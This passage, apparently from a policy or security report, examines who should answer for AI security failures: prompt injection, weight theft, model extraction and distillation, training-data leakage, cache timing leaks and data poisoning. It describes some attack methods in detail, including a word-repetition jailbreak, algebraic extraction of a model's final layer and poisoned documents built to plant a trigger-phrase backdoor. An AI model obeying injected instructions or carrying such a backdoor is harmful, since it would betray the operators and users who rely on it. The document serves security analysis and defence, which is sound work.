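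Full compensation works badly when security depends on the least protected copy of the weights. An operator that is certain to be compensated for its losses has no reason to protect its copy, and the developer's work to protect the other copy is then wasted. Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a company that falls below it pays the other's losses. Companies can write the same rule into a contract.

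A fine for failure requires someone to notice the failure, and a poisoned model can misbehave for months before anyone does. A negligence rule requires someone to see how much work each company did. If no one can detect the failure or check the work, it is safer to give the duty to a party that would lose heavily from doing it badly, even if another party could do it for less.

It also matters who commits first. If the operator can credibly announce that it won't do any testing, the developer will do 0.69 units and P will fall to 0.50. The operator's expected gain rises from 3.23 to 4.00 because it saves the cost of testing. Varian advises having the party with less at stake relative to its costs commit first, which here is the developer. Developers can commit first by publishing what they have tested before customers sign. An operator that puts "all security testing by supplier" in its tender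 is trying to commit first.

Real companies don't know each other's costs this precisely. But they can usually tell whether one party's work can replace another's, and that is the main thing they need from the model.

### Making providers answer for those downstream

In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, led a group of agencies in publishing guidelines for secure AI development. CISA (2023) said the approach prioritises ownership of security outcomes for customers. Under the guidelines, as quoted by SC Media, providers of AI components should "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further ...", because those users usually lack the visibility or expertise to understand and address the risks.

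There is a good case for making the developer answer for its customers' losses. An operator can't retrain a closed model. The developer can also build a filter or run a test once for all its customers, whereas operators would each have to repeat the work. In Varian's terms, the developer often has the lowest cost of preventing losses but too little at stake, and making it answer for those losses corrects that.

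The laboratory that trained a model should share responsibility for it with the organisations that build on it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), the guidelines are aimed mainly at providers that use models hosted by another organisation or reached through an external API. An insurer that builds a chatbot for policyholders on another organisation's model is therefore a provider too. It is also the laboratory's user, and it owes its policyholders the same care it expects from the laboratory.

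According to SecurityWeek, the guidelines also say that providers should tell users about risks they can't mitigate and advise them how to use the system securely. Someone then has to decide whether to use the system despite those risks, and a developer with thousands of customers isn't in a position to make that decision for each of them.

### Making the deploying organisation answer

The alternative is to hold the organisation that uses a system responsible. OWASP's default is that whoever builds and deploys a system is responsible for dealing with threats to it, although it recognises that these may be different organisations. An article from ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, compares the model's developer to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the customer to a driver. The manufacturer has to make a safe car, but a driver who causes an accident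 by speeding is responsible for it.

The strongest argument for this position is the operator's knowledge. The same model can draft job advertisements or read medical claims, and only the operator knows which it is doing, what data it can access and how much harm a mistake would do. The operator can also decide not to use a language model at all. It often has the most to lose, so it will do some of the work without being asked, as in the numerical example.

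Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot giving a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares by arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity. It lost and had to pay $812.02. CoSAI (2026), in an article introducing its framework, says that nobody at the airline had been clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise. The case concerned a wrong answer to an ordinary question, so it doesn't settle who should pay when an attacker causes the harm.

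The comparison with cars is less convincing for security. A driver can feel that the brakes are soft, but an operator may get no sign that a model contains a backdoor. A driver is also normally the only person steering, whereas prompt injection lets a stranger steer a model by putting instructions in the content it reads. Operators should be responsible for their own choices, but they can't make up for a defect that only the developer can find.

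### One accountable party for each component

CoSAI divides a system into components and requires "exactly one accountable party" for each, rather than choosing between developers and operators in general. Several companies can still share the work.

The rule is meant to stop arguments after an incident, when the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. It could also prevent some incidents. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that more redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free riding. If two people can each do a key check, each may do it less carefully because the other is there. Naming one person still allows a second check, but that person can't use it as an excuse for skipping the first.

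CoSAI mostly follows its own rule. Each of the 17 rows in its tables for individual components names one accountable party. But another table, which lists the evidence each layer of the system should produce, names two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

| Layer | Accountable parties in CoSAI's evidence table |
|---|---|
| Information | Customer organisation and model provider |
| Application | Application developer and agent platform provider |
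| Platform | Platform provider and model provider |

A layer contains several components, so two parties could each be accountable for different ones. The component table divides accountability this way in the platform layer, with the platform provider accountable for computing infrastructure and the model provider for the rest. It also divides accountability in the information layer. In the application layer, however, the application developer is accountable in all four rows, and the agent platform has only a supporting role.

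Highly autonomous agents are a more serious exception, because CoSAI gives the agent platform "shared accountability" with the application developer for how the agents behave. An unclear division of responsibility would do the most damage in these systems because nobody is watching each step.

Dividing responsibility for the agent's behaviour into smaller duties could resolve the exception. CoSAI's article does this for an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for the limits on what it can agree to, and the company using it for the business rules and for deciding when a person must step in. No single party controls whether the agent behaves well, but each of these duties is within one party's control.

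The rule must also be applied carefully when security depends on the weakest link. If three companies hold copies of the weights, "security of the weights" is too broad to be one component, because the company named as accountable can't protect the other two copies. Each copy should have its own entry. The rule suits a best-shot duty, such as keeping a backup, much better because one company can do it for everyone.

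Even a perfect table of responsibilities wouldn't determine who bears the consequences of a failure. CoSAI says its framework leaves those consequences to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

### Who answers for prompt injection

Prompt injection is the hardest duty to place because no party can fully prevent it while models can't separate instructions from data. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. More effort by the developer doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated. The developer may therefore not be the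 most efficient party to rely on, even though only it can retrain the model.

CoSAI uses an injection as its main worked example. An attacker gets past the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot and obtains personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability among four parties:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
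- The platform provider answers for protections such as isolating customers from each other, which limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access, and having a plan for incidents.

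The framework includes model providers among those responsible, which is significant because its contributors include the model developers Meta and Anthropic. But "accountable for susceptibility" is vague when every current model is susceptible. It could mean paying for every successful injection or only mentioning the problem in the documentation.

Some vendors reportedly accept much less. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* says that when researchers reported flaws in several AI tools, the vendors "almost universally" replied that these weren't their problem, and treated prompt injection as out of scope. The author's company finds such flaws, so it may profit from concern about them. The claim is hard to check because the article names neither the company nor the vendors.

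The vendors' published terms for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, are more mixed. OpenAI (2026) launched a programme in March that covers cases where third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Microsoft gives its highest severity rating, "Critical", to an injection that steals another user's data without that user doing anything. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the example of an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

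Anthropic's public policy from May 2026 is narrower. It covers flaws in infrastructure and code, excludes problems with a model's content and responses, and doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It might cover an injection that exploits a flaw in the code around the model, but not one that only gets the model to follow the injected instructions. When users let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edit files without asking, the policy also makes them responsible for the risk that other software will run those files.

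The exclusions are fairly consistent across companies. OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, in which users prompt a model to bypass its restrictions. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections that harm only the attacker, and tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Microsoft's terms for a hacking event in early 2026 excluded badly designed agents that customers had built.

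Vendors generally accept reports of prompt injection attacks on other people through the vendors' own finished products, so the claim that they treat all prompt injection as out of scope is too broad. They generally leave customers to deal with what those customers build. This can leave a gap when, for example, a researcher hijacks an assistant that an insurer built on OpenAI's API, because the flaw isn't clearly in an OpenAI product and the insurer can't retrain the model.

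OpenAI's threshold leaves another gap, because an attack must work at least half the time to qualify for payment. If an injection works one time in ten, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The insurer therefore has to plan for attacks that fall below the threshold.

Paying a bounty also doesn't commit a company to warning its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that a researcher hijacked coding tools from all three companies and obtained secrets such as access keys. All three paid bounties, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from Microsoft's GitHub, but published no advisories, so users of older versions didn't know they were at risk. An operator that wants warnings should ask for them in its contract.

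One effective barrier outside the model can stop an injected instruction from becoming an action, so protecting each action is what Varian calls a best-shot problem. But the assistant may have a dozen tools, and an attacker needs only one without a barrier, so protecting all of them is a weakest-link problem. Only the party that connects the tools can put a barrier around each one. The following division gives each part of the duty to a party that can carry it out.

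| Part of the duty | Who should answer for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the model's susceptibility, measure it and tell customers the results | Developer of the model | Only it can retrain the model, and its tests serve every customer |
| Keep an attack on one customer from reaching others | Host or platform provider | It controls the shared machines |
| Limit what the model can read and do while it handles untrusted text | Company that connects the tools and data | It controls every tool |
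| Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and lead the response to an incident | Operator | It knows the use and deals with the people affected |

If the insurer builds its own assistant, it has both of the last two duties. In a dispute with its supplier over a stolen claims file, the insurer should be held responsible if it let the assistant email files to anyone while reading a claimant's letter. It knew, or should have known, that some prompt injections would succeed. The supplier should be held responsible if it concealed test results that would have changed the insurer's decision.

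The supplier of a finished application chooses most of the tools and should be responsible for their limits, even if it blames the user for a successful injection. The customer is responsible for the settings it can change and the data it connects. If the supplier won't accept that division, the customer can keep sensitive data out of the application.

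## Keeping models and data confidential

A trained model can leak in four main ways. Someone can steal its weights, copy it by sending it queries, recover training data from it, or read what its users type. A different party controls each of these risks, and when training data or user inputs leak, that party is rarely the one harmed.

### Theft of weights

Copies of a model's weights are usually stored in several places, including training machines, backups, the servers that answer customers and sometimes the customers' own computers. A thief needs only one copy, and could get it by stealing a password, exploiting unpatched software, bribing an employee or entering the data centre. RAND (2024), an American research institute, warned in a study of weight security that strong protection elsewhere doesn't help if one copy is easier to reach.

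Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, and a Mistral model leaked in 2024. At least one was among the most capable models of its time, and arguably both were. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer, so neither leak seems to have started with a break-in at the developer. A developer that gives secret weights to a customer relies on that customer's security as well as its own.

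RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and proposed five security levels. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
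| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limits in SL4 rely on weights being large and answers being short. At one megabyte per second, a line can carry about 250,000 tokens of text each second, but a thief would need almost 12 days to send out a one-terabyte file, which gives the security team time to notice. The limits protect smaller models less well. The 70 billion weights of Apertus take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thief could send out a fine-tuned copy in 39 hours. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits, which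 some thought would badly disrupt legitimate work, and about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the low tens.

Developers rarely place themselves on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies' levels aren't public and that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A company that allows weights on laptops misses one of the basic SL2 measures.

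Companies publish claims about their own security scales. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data. ASL-3 isn't equivalent to RAND's SL3, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and ASL-3 left out those who already had access to systems that process the weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's levels for models with particular capabilities, but doesn't report which levels Google has achieved.

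The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels, and some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet achievable. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements that they hope will make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection.

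No developer can build these protections alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers must approach chipmakers years in advance because hardware protections take that long to design. They also want security requirements to apply to subcontractors, and they doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

The developer should be accountable for its copies, including those on rented machines, since it decides how many exist and where they go. The host has to guard the buildings and control its employees. An insurer that fine-tunes Apertus should likewise be accountable for its version. Foreign intelligence services probably don't want the insurer's claims model, but a disgruntled employee might, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders. The insurer should therefore adopt at least SL3's access approvals.

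### Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction needs no break-in. The attacker is a customer, or looks like one, and learns from the answers.

The attack that recovered one layer of OpenAI's production models, by Carlini and colleagues in 2024, relied on some simple algebra. In its last step, a language model turns x, a list of h internal numbers, into z, a list with one score for every token in its vocabulary:

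z = Wx

W is the table of weights in the final layer, and h is the model's hidden dimension. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. An attacker who collects more than h score lists can find h by counting how many are linearly independent. The same lists then reveal W, apart from a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

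Zhou and colleagues report that the attack cost less than $20, and that Carlini's team estimated a cost below $2,000 for the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo. The attack worked because the API returned log-probabilities, which are the model's token scores in another form, or let customers push the model towards chosen tokens. Providers then restricted these features. One layer isn't a usable model, but the case illustrates why the duty lies with the provider, since only the provider could change the interface.

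Distillation copies a model's abilities, but not its weights, by training a new model on its answers. Developers routinely do this to their own models to make cheaper versions. An early study by Gudibande and colleagues found that imitators mostly learned a model's style and little of its knowledge or skill, but more recent results are less reassuring for developers. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic tested copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A copy trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning therefore weakens distillation but doesn't prevent it.

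The scale of distillation attacks has grown quickly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

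The numbers reported by September were much larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges between May and July and attributed them to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a legitimate coding agent could easily match. A limit on each account, one of the SL3 measures, therefore wouldn't reliably separate these accounts from legitimate ones.

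These accusations come from a competitor, Anthropic, and rest largely on network and account data that outsiders can't inspect. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory published in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

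It is less clear how much the copying helped, because the number of exchanges measures effort, not ability gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory can gain a lot in areas where it has no training process of its own, but most distillation is fairly harmless work such as cleaning up existing data.

In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the company reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. 许 describes three kinds of defence:

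- Newer API accounts can't edit Claude's record of a conversation, which attackers had done to draw out hidden reasoning.
- A classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it into another language. Its false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and must pay for blocked requests.

The result is promising, but the figure is Anthropic's own and can cover only the distillers the company has detected. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring "reasoning tokens", so distillation of ordinary answers may have fallen by less. The safeguards also affect honest customers. If the error rate applies to single requests, a customer that sends 10,000 a day could lose up to ten of them and still have to pay.

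Blocking distillers also loses the provider money, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens, and warned that attackers would move to less protected models if other developers didn't do the same. A provider with weaker finances might prefer not to look hard for distillers. That is a reason to make it accountable in its contracts with anyone whose data or fine-tuned models it hosts, since the copying would harm them too.

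Providers also need help from the companies that resell their models. Distillers spread requests across APIs, cloud platforms and gateways, so each company sees only part of the pattern. NSA, CISA and FBI want these companies to compare what they see. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which is riskier for other customers. If the provider wrongly suspects a customer, that customer would unknowingly get worse answers, which breaches the integrity of the service. Openly refusing the request is better, because the customer can then complain.

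An operator has to protect its access keys and limit how much each user can ask, or its public chatbot becomes another route to the developer's model. It should also assume that users can find out which model the chatbot runs on and what its system prompt says. Zhou and colleagues cite a tool, LLMmap, that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy after eight interactions. Other researchers have extracted system prompts from production services with simple text queries. An insurer, for example, shouldn't put passwords or confidential pricing rules in a system prompt, even if the model is instructed to keep the prompt secret.

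### Recovering training data from a model

Researchers measure how much a model has memorised by looking for prompts that make it continue with text from the training set. Zhou and colleagues report that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's size and of the number of duplicates. Going from 10 copies of a passage to 100 therefore adds about as much memorisation as going from 1 to 10. Removing duplicates takes less effort than most other protections, but it has to happen before training.

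Researchers got around ChatGPT's safety training by telling the model to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes output training data instead, at about 150 times the normal rate.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues produced some of the strongest results on extracting training text from commercial models in January 2026. They gave four models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. From *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 76.8 per cent nearly verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent of a book, but only after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all four. The results should concern publishers, but they don't show that an attacker could recover a web page that appeared once in the training data, because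 few texts appear online as often as Harry Potter.

A membership inference attack tries to find out only whether a particular record was in the training set, but that can be enough to do harm. If a hospital trained a model on cancer patients' records, knowing that someone's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis. The attacker typically checks whether the model is unusually confident about a text compared with slightly altered versions of it.

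Membership inference attacks mostly fail against pretraining data. Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which they did barely better than guessing. Many earlier successes came from flawed tests, in which the texts used for training differed from the other texts in some other way, such as their dates. Attacks on fine-tuned models have had more success, so the pretraining results offer little reassurance to a data owner whose letters will be used for fine-tuning.

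Protections around a model can also leak information about its training data. If a developer adds a filter that blocks any answer copied from that data, an attacker can get the model to repeat a suspected passage and see whether the filter blocks it. If it does, the passage was in the data.

A company may also have secrets that aren't in any single record. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that sells a model trained on its loans. A buyer may be able to infer the bank's overall default rate, even if customers' names were removed from the data. The buyer trains many models on datasets with different default rates, learns how the rate affects a model's weights or answers, and uses that pattern to estimate the rate from the bank's model.

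### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is the main way to limit, with a mathematical guarantee, what a model reveals about any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including or leaving out one record hardly changes the probability of getting any particular kind of model. The number ε (epsilon) limits the change, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual method is noisy SGD, which adds random noise to each adjustment of the weights.

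Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a claimant's letter was in the training data. If δ is negligible, ε limits how sure the attacker can become by studying the model.

| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful. Still, a developer that advertises "differential privacy" with ε = 8 is promising very little privacy.

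The number δ (delta) is an allowance for cases in which the limit fails. It must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A method that published one random letter out of a million would satisfy the formula with δ equal to one in a million, but it would still expose a letter the data owner wanted kept private.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The company found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages.

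VaultGemma's privacy protection greatly reduced its accuracy. It answered about 11 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with about 40 per cent for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. An insurer can avoid some of this loss by starting from an ordinary public model and adding noise only while fine-tuning on its letters. The privacy guarantee then covers the letters but not the original pretraining data.

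The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences gets much weaker protection. If a claimant wrote five letters and the guarantee covers one letter at ε = 2, the guarantee for the claimant is only ε = 10. The insurer should therefore ask for protection per claimant. Differential privacy also doesn't hide totals and averages, so the bank with the secret default rate needs a different defence. Yang and colleagues propose training the model against a simulated attacker that adapts to each new defence. They argue that adding noise makes a shared model less accurate and therefore harder to sell.

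### Who decides how much leakage is acceptable

The data owner should set the privacy limit, ε, because it knows what the records contain and who would be harmed if they leaked. A developer can't tell from a file of claims letters that one of them would reveal an undisclosed illness to an employer. The developer also has a reason to choose a large ε, since it gets a more accurate model while others bear the risk.

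But only the developer can enforce the limit, because the noise has to be added during training and nobody can lower ε afterwards without retraining. The owner should therefore state the unit of protection, the largest acceptable ε and δ, and the extraction tests that the model must pass. The developer should reply with the expected loss of accuracy before training begins. If that loss would make the model useless, the owner can relax the limit, remove the most sensitive letters or cancel the project.

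The custodian has to keep a running total of the privacy loss (ε) from every model trained on the same letters, because a second developer may not know about the first. Two models trained at ε = 2 can together reveal as much as one trained at ε = 4.

Without such a guarantee, an operator that receives the finished weights shouldn't share them more widely than the owner would share the letters themselves. (Whether the law also treats the weights as personal data is a separate question.)

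### The breach at Mercor

Data can also leak before training, and differential privacy does not prevent this. The 2026 breach at the data supplier Mercor, through the compromised LiteLLM library, may have exposed its customers' training methods as well as personal data.

Training methods are hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this kind of know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. A data supplier necessarily learns part of it, because the tasks it is asked to write and their grading criteria reveal what the developer wants the model to do.

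Mercor should be accountable for the systems it ran and the libraries it chose. Its customers could have limited the damage by giving it fewer details, dividing sensitive projects among suppliers and requiring it to delete material after delivery. However, each extra supplier is another company that might be careless. Meta suspended its work with Mercor only after the breach, too late to protect anything Mercor already held.

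### Exposure of what users type

When the insurer's staff use a hosted model, the provider receives everything they enter. The first protection is for the provider to keep less of this data, since a thief can't steal data the provider has deleted.

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The obligation lasted until September and didn't cover business customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store conversations. For sensitive claims, the insurer should prefer such an agreement to a promise of deletion after 30 days.

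People may also read conversations to investigate abuse or improve the model. In 2025, Google told users of its consumer Gemini app that human reviewers saw some of their chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. Business terms are usually stricter, but they don't apply when an employee pastes a claims letter into a personal account, so the operator has to give staff an approved service and tell them to use it.

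Sometimes the provider passes the input to another company. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending live customer conversations, some containing sensitive information, through Claude and using the answers as training data. If this is true, the customers' conversations reached a company they had never dealt with, and no setting in the application would have prevented it.

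Text can still reveal personal details even if an operator removes names before sending it. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred people's location and income from ordinary writing with high accuracy. It is safer to leave out whole passages the task doesn't need.

#### Leaks between customers

A provider may cache its work on a prompt and reuse it for other prompts that start the same way. If customers share the cache, it can expose one customer's input to another. An attacker on the same service can guess the start of someone else's prompt, send the guess, and time the reply. A fast reply means the guess was right. The attacker can then add another word and try again, rebuilding the prompt piece by piece.

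Gu and colleagues audited 17 commercial API providers in late 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those shared the cache between users. Some may have changed this since.

Only the party that runs the serving software can fix the problem. It can give each customer a separate cache, but then it loses most of the savings from sharing. Zhou and colleagues describe a compromise called SafeKV, which shares only the entries it classifies as harmless. SafeKV stopped more than 94 per cent of timing attacks on average and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches did. Because SafeKV relies on software to recognise sensitive text, the insurer should still insist on its own cache for claims letters.

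Many services send an answer one token at a time, so someone watching the network can tell the length of each token from the size of its packet, even though the packet is encrypted. Researchers used only these lengths to reconstruct 29 per cent of the responses from commercial assistants and identify the topic of 55 per cent. The provider can prevent this by sending tokens in groups or padding the packets to equal size.

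#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep data secret even from the provider. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. The customer's program checks the attestation and sends the data only if the software is the approved version. The same technique can protect a developer's weights on a customer's machine, which is why SL4 includes it.

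Slowdown is no longer a serious obstacle to hardware-based protection. Zhou and colleagues report a slowdown below 7 per cent for most queries on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Purely cryptographic methods, which don't require trust in the hardware, are far slower. One took about five minutes per token with a model of seven billion weights, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

A customer can rely on confidential computing only if the provider offers it and lets the customer check the attestation. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial products don't claim to resist physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore defends well against a curious administrator but less well against a host whose staff can open the machine.

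### Who answers for each leak

| Leak | Accountable party | Supporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The developer for its own copies, and any customer for a copy it runs | Hosts guard the machines and control their staff. Chipmakers supply hardware isolation. |
| Copying through queries | The company that offers the API | Cloud platforms and gateways share signs of coordinated accounts. Operators protect their keys and limit their own users. |
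| Recovery of training data from a model | The developer that trains or fine-tunes it | The data owner sets the acceptable leakage. The custodian adds up the leakage from every model trained on the data. Operators restrict access to the weights. |
| Theft from a training-data supplier | The supplier | Developers send only what the work requires and demand deletion afterwards. |
| Exposure of stored user inputs | The provider, for everything it receives | The operator negotiates retention and review, removes unnecessary details and gives staff an approved service. |
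| Leaks between customers | The party that runs the serving software | Operators with sensitive data request a separate cache or a private deployment. |

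## Keeping models and data intact

Tampering with a model or its data harms whoever relies on the model's answers, and they may be separated by several contracts from the party whose systems were tampered with. Tampering can happen at the source of the data, in the training set, in the finished model file, at the hub that distributes the file, or on the server that answers customers. A check at one of these points reveals little about the others. For example, an operator can prove that it downloaded exactly the file the developer released, but that file can still contain a backdoor from poisoned data.

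### Poisoning data at its source

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how to do it and what it would cost. Their first method, described earlier, was to buy expired domains that a dataset lists. They studied ten image datasets that contain only a web address and a caption or name for each picture. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the pictures in either of two large ones, LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

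That is more than an attacker needs. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on it. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model misclassified a picture they had chosen. They also bought some of the expired domains and found, from the requests they logged, that people had downloaded the datasets more than 800 times while an attacker could have poisoned them.

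The second attack targets the copies of Wikipedia that developers use to train models. Wikipedia makes these copies twice a month with a program that goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before the program copies it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live page within minutes, but the bad text stays in the copy.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison two of the datasets and found none. Their work shows that poisoning was cheap in 2023, but it doesn't show that poisoning was common.

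Both attacks have inexpensive defences, but the dataset's publisher has to introduce them. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them. The publisher of a list can include a cryptographic hash of each picture, so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. The publishers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks.

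Hashes also flag harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. In one later download of LAION-400M, about 183 million of the 408 million pictures differed noticeably from the originals, and none of the domains the researchers examined looked malicious. Rejecting every changed picture would have removed more than 40 per cent of the dataset, so a developer would be strongly tempted to switch the check off. Two older datasets had hashes, but nearly all the programs for downloading them ignored the hashes. The publisher's duty to supply hashes is therefore of little use unless the developer also has a duty to check them.

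### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, since even 0.1 per cent of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attack requires a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

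The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

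At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model gave it no protection. A likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

Nobody has run this experiment on a model as large as Apertus, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were enough for Apertus too, the attacker would need to supply only one in every 36 million training tokens.

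In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The poisoned model did about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks, so an operator comparing scores wouldn't notice the poisoning.

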